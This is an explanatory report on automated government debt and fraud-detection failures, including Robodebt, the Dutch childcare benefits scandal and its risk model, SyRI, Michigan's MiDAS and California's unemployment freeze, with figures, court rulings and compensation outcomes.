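Some people who eventually proved that they owed nothing were still harmed, because they had to search for old records while under suspicion.

Some recipients had been overpaid. People with irregular hours had difficulty reporting their income correctly because their paydays didn't match the fortnights the benefits office used. But the program did not clearly explain to overpaid recipients what they owed or why. The commission could not establish how many of their debts were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

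Hardly any of this was fraud. The commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was "miniscule", although ministers had given the public a different impression. The government had announced the program alongside a task force that included federal police officers, and it often mentioned the two together. The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services in 2016 and 2017, knew people were confusing fraud with accidental overpayment but did not publicly clarify the difference.

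### How many people, and how much money?

Published figures on Robodebt differ because they measure different things. The total of 866,857 is the number of mismatches the department planned to review, and one person could have several. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayments of almost A$752 million.

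The commission gave a similar figure for refunds, A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and put the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. The second figure presumably includes the refunded debts, because it is so close to the total debt the government had raised. Adding the two figures would then count the refunded debts twice.

The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims but doesn't explain the number. The figure may include people who received a letter and had to defend themselves but never had an averaged debt.

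The department's early statistics were misleading because they counted its own unproven calculations as successes. It announced that about 80% of the letters it sent from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, but this included debts that the system had calculated by averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received averaged debts, 76% of everyone in the online program. This was a greater problem than the remaining 20% of letters, which critics called an error rate. A letter that only asks a question isn't necessarily a mistake if it ends without a debt.

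The program also failed to save money. The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the commission estimated that the program saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up. The net cost was about A$565 million.

### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the program began, lawyers at Social Services identified its central problem. They advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 brief to ministers therefore said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Social Services minister, signed the brief and asked the departments to develop the proposal.

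Within two weeks, officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The version that ministers considered later that month said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The plan had not changed, and the commission found the statement false.

The promised savings explain much of this. Morrison had publicly described himself as a "welfare cop", the government wanted budget cuts, and the savings depended on averaging. A law to allow averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which would have provoked opposition in Parliament. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

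The same pressure affected how officials handled later evidence. The pilot results implied that about 60% of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but a manager told them it would not go to her. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns about the reviews in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell a year later. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

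By January 2017, newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts. Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned the program or changed it drastically then. Instead, it defended the program in the media and singled out some of the recipients who had complained.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped Robodebt. When he asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent him a new opinion that approved the practice as a last resort without citing any law. The department sent the 2014 advice only after he pressed for more, and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. His report in April 2017 concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the program was lawful.

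Some recipients won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Its members set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. One of the clearest rulings came on March 8, 2017. Human Services could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where a loss would have been harder to ignore. Instead, it corrected the individual cases and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

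In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the practice was not permissible. The department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised. Human Services had already avoided receiving a critical report it had commissioned from PricewaterhouseCoopers.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. In September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, received the opinion five weeks later. On November 19, he announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The government settled Amato's case soon afterward.

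The commission found that Robert, when defending the program in interviews, cited statistics on the debts' accuracy "which he knew could not be right". He argued that Cabinet solidarity, the convention that ministers support collective decisions in public, obliged him to defend government programs. The commission rejected this, because supporting a policy doesn't require a minister to make false statements of fact about it.

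Many officials only had to leave out a word, delay a document or avoid asking a question for the deception to work, and no single official had to invent all of it. Each new statement relied on an earlier one, so a reader of the Ombudsman's report could easily believe that someone else had checked the law.

### Repayment and accountability

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. That November it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. On top of the refunds, the settlement provided A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. Around 400,000 people shared this money. More than half received less than A$300, and a quarter less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

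The royal commission's findings led to a 2024 appeal against that settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The Federal Court of Australia (2026) approved the agreement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800.

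The New Daily also puts the program's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the canceled debts and the two settlements, although the government had no right to much of the canceled debt. Payments under the new settlement should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

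Few officials have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it, and in March it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation, because key admissions to the investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

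The anti-corruption body made no recommendations. It judged that existing reforms were enough to prevent similar corruption, Information Age reported. That conclusion concerns officials who mislead each other, but an agency acting in good faith could still build an inaccurate debt system.

Two of the royal commission's recommendations addressed that risk. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems.

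If the rules had been public, people would probably have found the averaging error sooner, since anyone can check the arithmetic with a few payslips. But welfare groups had identified the error by December 2016, and the program continued for almost three more years. Individual appeals did not stop it either. An auditor who finds that a whole method is wrong would therefore need enough authority to make the department respond.

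Published sources up to late 2026 do not show that either recommendation has become law. In March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

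## Why did the Dutch tax authority treat thousands of parents as fraudsters?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of families between about 2005 and 2019 and treated many of them as fraudsters. Robodebt had produced false debts by averaging people's income, but many of the Dutch parents had made a small mistake, such as losing a receipt or paying a daycare center slightly too little. Officials responded by taking back the whole year's benefit.

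The tax authority used an algorithm that discriminated against foreigners, but it only chose which applications an official would check. Although popular accounts often blame the algorithm, most of the recognized victims seem to have got into trouble in other ways.

### A benefit paid in advance

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents spend on daycare or a childminder, depending on their income. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

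The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance, within eight weeks of an application and usually before it can check anything. Parents estimate their income and the hours of care they will need. After the year ends, the office works out what they were entitled to, and parents who earned more or used less care than they estimated must repay the difference.

This system creates debts for honest people. Final settlements of Dutch benefits still lead to more than half a million large repayment demands a year. The system is also easy to defraud, because a criminal can collect the advance and disappear before the settlement.

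In 2013, people in the Netherlands learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians went home with a little of the money, and the group kept the rest. The benefits office had been paying more attention to fraud since 2011, partly for political reasons, and the "Bulgarian fraud" led it to pay even more.

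The fraud was real, but it involved newly registered people who did not really live in the Netherlands. It revealed very little about families whose children went to daycare every week. Checking new addresses and bank accounts before the first payment would probably have been more effective against such a group than demanding receipts from parents.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Parents have to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. The junior minister responsible for benefits told parliament that, until late 2019, the benefits office applied the rules so strictly that an official could stop and reclaim a parent's benefit if some information was missing or the parent had left a small part of that contribution unpaid (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022).

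Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and has to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she paid only part of that €2,000, she would lose the entire benefit under the all-or-nothing rule, whereas a proportionate rule would let her keep the benefit for the share of the costs she had paid.

| Amount she failed to pay | Repayment under a proportionate rule | Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule |
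|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €200 | €167 | €10,000 |
| €1,000 | €833 | €10,000 |
| €2,000 | €1,667 | €10,000 |

A parent who was €200 short on her contribution would have to repay 60 times what a proportionate rule would require. She would owe as much as a parent who had contributed nothing, so the size of the debt did not reflect how seriously she had broken the rules.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld this strict reading for years, which gave the benefits office some reason to think it was acting lawfully. In October 2019, the court ruled that the office could instead award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. The law had not changed, which suggests that the strict reading had never been the only one available.

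### Investigating whole childcare agencies

In 2013, the tax authority also set up a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to pursue people who organized fraud for others. The team mostly investigated childcare agencies, because the benefits office believed they often played an important part in such fraud. Parents who used a suspected agency then came under suspicion as a group.

In the best-known case, the benefits office stopped payments to families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined the office's treatment of 232 of these families and found it disproportionately harsh. A daycare center in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit and that nearly all of those parents were of foreign origin, according to the tax news service Nextens.

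If an agency has been forging invoices, fraud may well be common among its customers. But evidence against an agency is much weaker evidence against each parent, who may have paid the invoices in good faith. The office stopped everyone's benefit before examining their individual cases, which penalized parents as if the accusation against them were correct.

The investigators also used nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that they sometimes counted applications by nationality and included nationality in database searches after a tip about fraud. In two cases, they asked for a list of all applicants with a particular nationality. The authority judged this use unlawful and discriminatory because the office had not shown that it needed nationality to find organized fraud.

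### How the risk classification model chose applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran a statistical model every month before it paid childcare and rent benefits. Developers trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application, and each change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare center.

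The model selected applications for officials to examine but did not determine whether anyone was entitled to benefit. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8 and used any remaining capacity for those with the next highest scores. They could not see which indicators had produced a score. A new applicant received no money until the check was finished, while a parent who had reported a change continued to receive the old amount.

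One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants who were not received a higher risk score. The model did not use their specific nationality, and it treated dual nationals as Dutch. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the data protection authority could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018.

Nationality has some relevance to childcare benefit, because foreigners need a legal right to live in the Netherlands to claim it. But the model had no indicator for whether they had that right. A French woman registered in Utrecht could be as entitled to the benefit as her Dutch neighbor and still get a higher score. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the office could have used a less intrusive method, and that distinguishing applicants by nationality was out of proportion to its purpose. It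 also found that the office did not need to store the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

The benefits office's director argued, correctly, that foreign nationality alone could never produce a high score. But the office checked only the applications at the top of a ranking, so a few extra points for nationality could move someone into that group.

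Removing the indicator would not have made the selection neutral. A later government analysis found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. Most of them stood out on several indicators, so changing one would often have made no difference. Another indicator measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, which the office used to estimate how long they had been in the country.

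The office dropped the citizenship indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. It stopped using the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

### Was the model any good at finding errors?

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from January 2024, covers 26,054 childcare benefit applications from 2014 to 2019 that the risk model selected for manual review. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of them, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. If every stop and reduction was correct, the model's precision for overpayments was about 63%.

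But many of the cuts came from the checking process. Officials sent letters asking for evidence in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946 of them. The law required them to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. In 6,699 cases, about two-thirds of all stoppages, they had asked for evidence but stopped the benefit without sending a reminder. Some procedures combined the reminder with the stoppage, so parents received the reminder after the benefit had stopped.

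Appeals also cast doubt on the cuts. In a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded at least partly. This success rate does not apply to all the cuts, because parents with a good case were presumably more likely to object and the sample deliberately included extra cases with certain outcomes. But the successful challenges do show that an official's correction was not reliable proof that the application had been wrong.

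If the office used such corrections as training examples, the model would have learned to find people who didn't answer letters. No published comparison shows what officials would have found in a random sample checked under the same strict rules, so nobody can tell how much better than chance the model was.

The office also treated errors as suspected fraud. It built the model to find incorrect applications, but the government presented it in 2013 as a measure against systematic benefit fraud. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published in February 2024, a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The inquiry also criticized the model for using indicators without statistical relevance and not correcting for bias.

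### The label and the register

The benefits office could mark a parent's debt as due to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet of grove schuld*) if it suspected that the parent had given false information on purpose, or if information was missing. In some periods, it applied the label automatically to any debt above a certain amount, according to the government study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

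The size of a debt cannot show whether a parent intended to commit fraud. The all-or-nothing rule made the problem worse, because a mother who was €200 short could owe €10,000, and that debt could then count as a sign of dishonesty. Childcare benefit is much larger than rent benefit, which may be why 12% of the childcare applications selected by the model led to the label, compared with about 1% of the rent applications.

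The label could prevent a parent from getting a payment plan based on what she could afford. She then had to repay thousands of euros on terms she could not meet, even if the original mistake had been small. The label could do more damage to a family's finances than a fine, and the office applied it much more often. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare applications the model selected, 2,023 received the label and 92 received a fine.

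The tax authority also wrongly refused debt restructuring to certain groups between 2012 and March 2021, according to the ministry memo *Tegemoetkomingsbeleid MSNP* (2024).

The fraud signalling register, FSV (*Fraudesignaleringsvoorziening*), was a separate database in which tax officials recorded signs of possible fraud. It covered more than childcare benefit and held records on about 270,000 people, many of whom never knew they were in it. The tax authority switched it off in February 2020 because it broke data protection law. A record in FSV could make an unproven suspicion last for years, but checks on benefit applications did not often lead to one. In a sample of 1,200 applications selected by the model, the benefits office entered only 28 applicants in FSV within a year.

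### How much of the harm did each part do?

The model selected childcare applications from 20,022 people, and by January 2024 the state had recognized 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal. That is roughly a tenth of all the victims it has recognized so far. The true share may be a little higher, because the count leaves out 2013 and the state recognized more victims after January 2024. The other nine-tenths came from group investigations, other lists and checks that did not use the model, but the figures do not include a count for each.

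Even for the tenth, selection was only the first step. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* compared applicants selected by the model with applicants the office checked because they received a lot of childcare benefit. Among 500 people in each group, 146 of those selected by the model and 145 of the others were recognized victims. Officials telephoned the people selected by the model slightly more often. They also marked them more often for a manual check of every later change, but this seldom led to new demands for evidence.

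The study suggests that a check was about equally dangerous for parents however the office had chosen the file. This is consistent with the all-or-nothing rule and officials' attitudes causing most of the damage. But the evidence has weaknesses. Both groups had been checked, so the comparison doesn't cover people the office left alone. The high-benefit list also used data prepared for the model, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën had told parliament. The benefits office's own staff reviewed the files, supervised by two outside professors, and did not judge whether the original decisions were right.

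Amnesty International thought the model played a much larger role. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it argued that using nationality was racial profiling and that officials couldn't oversee the model properly because it was opaque. It called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in such risk scores.

Amnesty's finding of discrimination is well supported and explains who was checked, but a check could ruin them because of the rule. If the office had chosen the same number of applications at random, it would have treated foreigners more fairly, but it would still have bankrupted families over small mistakes. With the biased model and a proportionate rule, foreigners would still have faced unfair delays and demands for paperwork, but far fewer would have ended up with crushing debts.

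The scores were also available outside the checks they were meant for, including to a screening team that helped start the group investigations. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined their wider use. According to the government's 2024 study, PwC concluded that using the scores in joint projects with other agencies had not directly led to benefit cuts.

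### Why nobody stopped it

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in November 2020. In its report the next month, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), it concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and the cabinet, but also parliament, which had passed harsh legislation, and the administrative courts, which had upheld it.

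The committee's decision to spread the blame was reasonable. The judges who heard parents' appeals accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so they had little reason to ask whether a debt was fair. Members of parliament had demanded tough action after the Bulgarian fraud, and few of them would have seen what that action did to a particular family.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal on January 15, 2021, but stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party won the most seats in the election two months later. A later cabinet acknowledged that there had been institutional racism (Ministerie van Financiën, *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen*, 2024).

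### Compensation in 2026

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. Every recognized victim receives at least €30,000, and the average payment is about €40,400. By the end of 2025, the state had spent just over €1.7 billion on these payments, which implies about 42,000 recognized victims.

At least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims may not have been victims, the newspaper NRC reported, citing internal documents and seven people closely involved, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and real victims had to wait longer as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven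 niets terug te betalen* (2026). The finance ministry will not ask for the money back.

The compensation process reversed the earlier one. A computer first checked each file for a reason to pay, and an official reviewed the file only if the computer found none. After such an injustice, the state had good reason to worry more about refusing a real victim than about paying someone who had not been harmed. But if NRC is right, at most about 22,000 of the people the state recognized as victims were real victims, and the counts of victims among people selected by the model are also too high.

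The basic assessments are nearly finished, but many parents are still waiting for a decision on further losses, such as a lost house or business. The outcome depends partly on which route they take. In 2025, members of parliament asked why one route paid an average of €72,937 and another about €26,000. The higher-paying route, run by the SGH foundation, was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's deadline at the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Thousands of formal objections are also unresolved, and the total budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

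Authorities also took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, and the government plans to apologize to them in January 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). The number does not show how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. A week later, three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

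### The SyRI judgment

Accounts of the scandal often mention SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a separate system that the Ministry of Social Affairs used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. Cities and national agencies could ask the ministry to run a project in a particular neighborhood. A central office combined their records under coded identities and applied a risk model. Inspectors then examined the people the model selected and could issue a risk report on anyone they judged worth investigating. Some cities, including Rotterdam and Amsterdam, later built their own risk scores.

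Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under that article, a government may interfere with privacy only if the interference has a legitimate purpose and is necessary and proportionate.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the government could use new technology for it. But it held that a government has a special responsibility when it uses such technology, and that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between the benefits and the intrusion.

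Much of the court's reasoning concerned secrecy. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behavior to avoid detection. It described the model as simple, the claimants suspected it was more sophisticated, and the court could not determine who was right. The state also had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them, which made it hard for them to challenge mistakes.

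Secrecy also kept anyone outside the government from checking whether SyRI discriminated. The state had used it only in neighborhoods it considered problem areas, and the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated or that using it only in these neighborhoods was unlawful in itself.

The court's other main concern was the amount of data. The law allowed agencies to combine 17 broad categories of records, including work, debts, housing, education and health insurance, and the court could hardly think of any personal data they excluded. No independent body had to decide in advance whether a particular project needed all the data. The court therefore declared the legislation unenforceable, and the government did not appeal. The court did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision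 under European data protection law.

The state had reason to keep the model from the public, since criminals who know the indicators can avoid them, but it should still have let an independent auditor see the model in confidence. The childcare model shows the danger of relying on an agency's own description. In 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not select applicants for extra checks by nationality, and its benefits director corrected this only in 2019. In December 2021, the government told parliament that the group investigations had not used the model's scores, then admitted four months later that they had. The data protection authority learned how the model treated nationality by visiting the benefits office and demanding its scorecards. It could not check the years before March 2016 because the office had kept no record of how it trained the model.

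## What happened when US states automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide whether people who had collected unemployment benefits were guilty of fraud. MiDAS averaged people's wages, much as Robodebt later did, but it also issued findings that people had lied. The state charged those people a penalty of up to four times the debt, and later reversed most of the findings. California is harder to judge because it froze more than a million claims during a real wave of fraud.

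### How MiDAS decided that someone had lied

Michigan law defines benefit fraud as an overpayment that results from an intentional false statement or omission, so the agency had to establish both that a person was overpaid and that they meant to deceive. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five of the accused, describes how MiDAS handled both questions.

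The agency asked employers what they had paid each worker in every week of a quarter. If an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. As with Robodebt, a person who worked for only part of the period could therefore appear to have unreported earnings from weeks when she was on benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally provided false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. If the claimant chose "I needed the money", MiDAS issued a fraud finding, even if they had denied any intent to deceive. It did the same if they answered that someone else had filed the claim for them, an answer a victim of identity theft might well choose.

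Many people never saw the questions. MiDAS posted them to the person's online benefits account and sent a generic email that did not mention fraud. Because the system reviewed claims from the previous six years, the questions often went to people who had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their accounts. People who had chosen paper mail got a letter at their last known address, and the agency kept using addresses even after mail sent there had been returned.

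Anyone who did not answer a questionnaire within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was found guilty of fraud by default. Federal labor officials later reviewed a set of these findings and found that most came from unreturned questionnaires.

MiDAS next issued two notices with the same title, often under different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the system billed them for the debt plus 1% monthly interest, then claimed their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not seen the questionnaire and learned of the finding only when she filed for bankruptcy.

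One of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too punitive and were reluctant to make them. The agency could have examined whether the staff's concern was justified.

### What does the 93% error rate mean?

In 2016, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings made by computer alone and decided that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then extended the review to every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

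| How the agency made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. If the 40,195 findings include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the rest.

The 93% is a share of fraud findings, so it does not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. That account may make the agency's original work look better than it was. Partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported that 72% of the reversals so far involved averaged wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress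 in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In those cases, the agency had not proved an overpayment either.

Some of the people the review cleared may have lied. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, because they had no evidence of intent. Lack of proof is a good reason to reverse a penalty, but it means the number of reversals shows how often the agency lacked evidence and is a poor estimate of how many people were innocent.

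Findings were reversed less often when an investigator was involved, which is some evidence that human involvement helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even with an investigator, 44% of the findings were reversed. Staff who decided cases used the same if-then rules as the computer, and some did no more than record that a questionnaire had not been returned.

Bad data made the problem worse. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained suggest that MiDAS often accused people without all the necessary information because of a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

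The accusations brought in money. The fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some of that money presumably came from people who had committed fraud. The agency eventually set out to refund more than $20.8 million.

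### Did the accused have a right to damages?

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September 2015, it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned his money.

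Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, had missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he no longer used. The state first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, a dispute that took until 2019 to resolve, and then that they could not claim damages at all.

The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the second argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Michigan's constitution forbids the state from taking property without due process, which in this case meant proper notice and a chance to be heard. The majority held that people can sue the state for damages over such a violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found ordinary benefit appeals inadequate because the claimants were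 challenging how the state had taken their property. Justice Viviano, in dissent, argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

At that stage of the case, the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not find that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. The state settled that fall for $20 million, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the process had been lawful. The agency later gave Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported.

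Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did worse in federal court. A judge refused to let them represent the other accused people, partly because MiDAS had treated people differently. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from the last four plaintiffs' claims. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the same court had earlier held that cutting off current benefits without notice or a hearing would clearly be unconstitutional. But these four had already stopped collecting benefits, and the agency had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took anything. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate. Its reasoning leaves people accused over old debts with less certain protection than people whose current benefits stop without warning, although people are most likely to miss an accusation when it concerns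 an old debt.

### California's mass freeze

California had a much better reason to act fast. It paid out about $20 billion in fraudulent unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021, including $810 million in the names of roughly 45,000 prisoners, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022).

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department had a Thomson Reuters subsidiary screen nearly 10 million claims. The subsidiary's tool flagged 1.1 million of them, and the department stopped payment on them all without warning. Claimants had to prove their identity to get their payments restored. Early reports, including Insurance Journal (2021), put the number of frozen claims at 1.4 million.

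About 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims proved legitimate, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. Those claimants went several weeks without benefits. The count includes only people who got through the identity check. Some honest people probably did not get through, and others may not have tried because their benefits had already run out. The tool's precision for identity theft was therefore probably no better than 45%.

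The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* credits the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. The department started using the tool only in December of that year, and the total exceeds the roughly 500,000 frozen claims that remained unverified. The department may have counted claims outside the freeze, but the assessment does not explain the difference. It describes a method for comparing the tool's flags with final decisions but does not give the resulting error rates. In January 2022, the department adjusted the tool's rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants.

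Unanswered requests also inflated the fraud figures. The department estimated that $1.3 billion of the fraud was in the state's regular unemployment program, but that estimate included people who had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure might be as low as $100 million. During the pandemic, the department also disqualified 3.4 million claims because the claimants had not responded to requests for information, while each of its field offices held about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of those claimants appealed, and 78% of them won.

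### What should California have done?

The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the department should have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. This would have protected most honest claimants. But if all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent and still paying the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, another 30 days of payments would have cost about $700 million. On the same assumptions, a four-week freeze withheld about $790 million from the 600,000 legitimate claimants. They could recover the money later, but they had no income during the freeze.

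If 45% of flagged claims are fraudulent, freezing a flagged claim is worthwhile only if missing a fraud does at least 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. That is more plausible for an organized theft ring than for an ordinary claim with one odd detail, so the department should have treated the two differently.

ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reports that the rush of people trying to verify themselves at the same time caused further delays. The department could instead have stopped payment at once where it had strong evidence, such as a match between a claimant and a current prisoner, and sent everyone else a warning with a firm deadline, in batches small enough for its identity service to handle.

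It could also have started with the riskiest program. About $18.7 billion of the suspected fraud, or 94%, was in temporary federal programs that lacked the regular program's basic safeguards. That was about 13% of the $146 billion those programs paid. Even on the department's high estimate, the share for state benefits was less than 4% of $35 billion. Those safeguards might have prevented most of the losses if they had been in place before the first payment.

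When officials considered renewing the anti-fraud contracts in 2022, the Legislative Analyst's Office objected that most of the risk had ended with the federal program. The department's director, Nancy Farias, replied that identity theft was continuing and that people had underestimated it. Both could be right, but continuing theft would justify only identity checks, not another freeze without warning.

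### Michigan's new tool for food assistance

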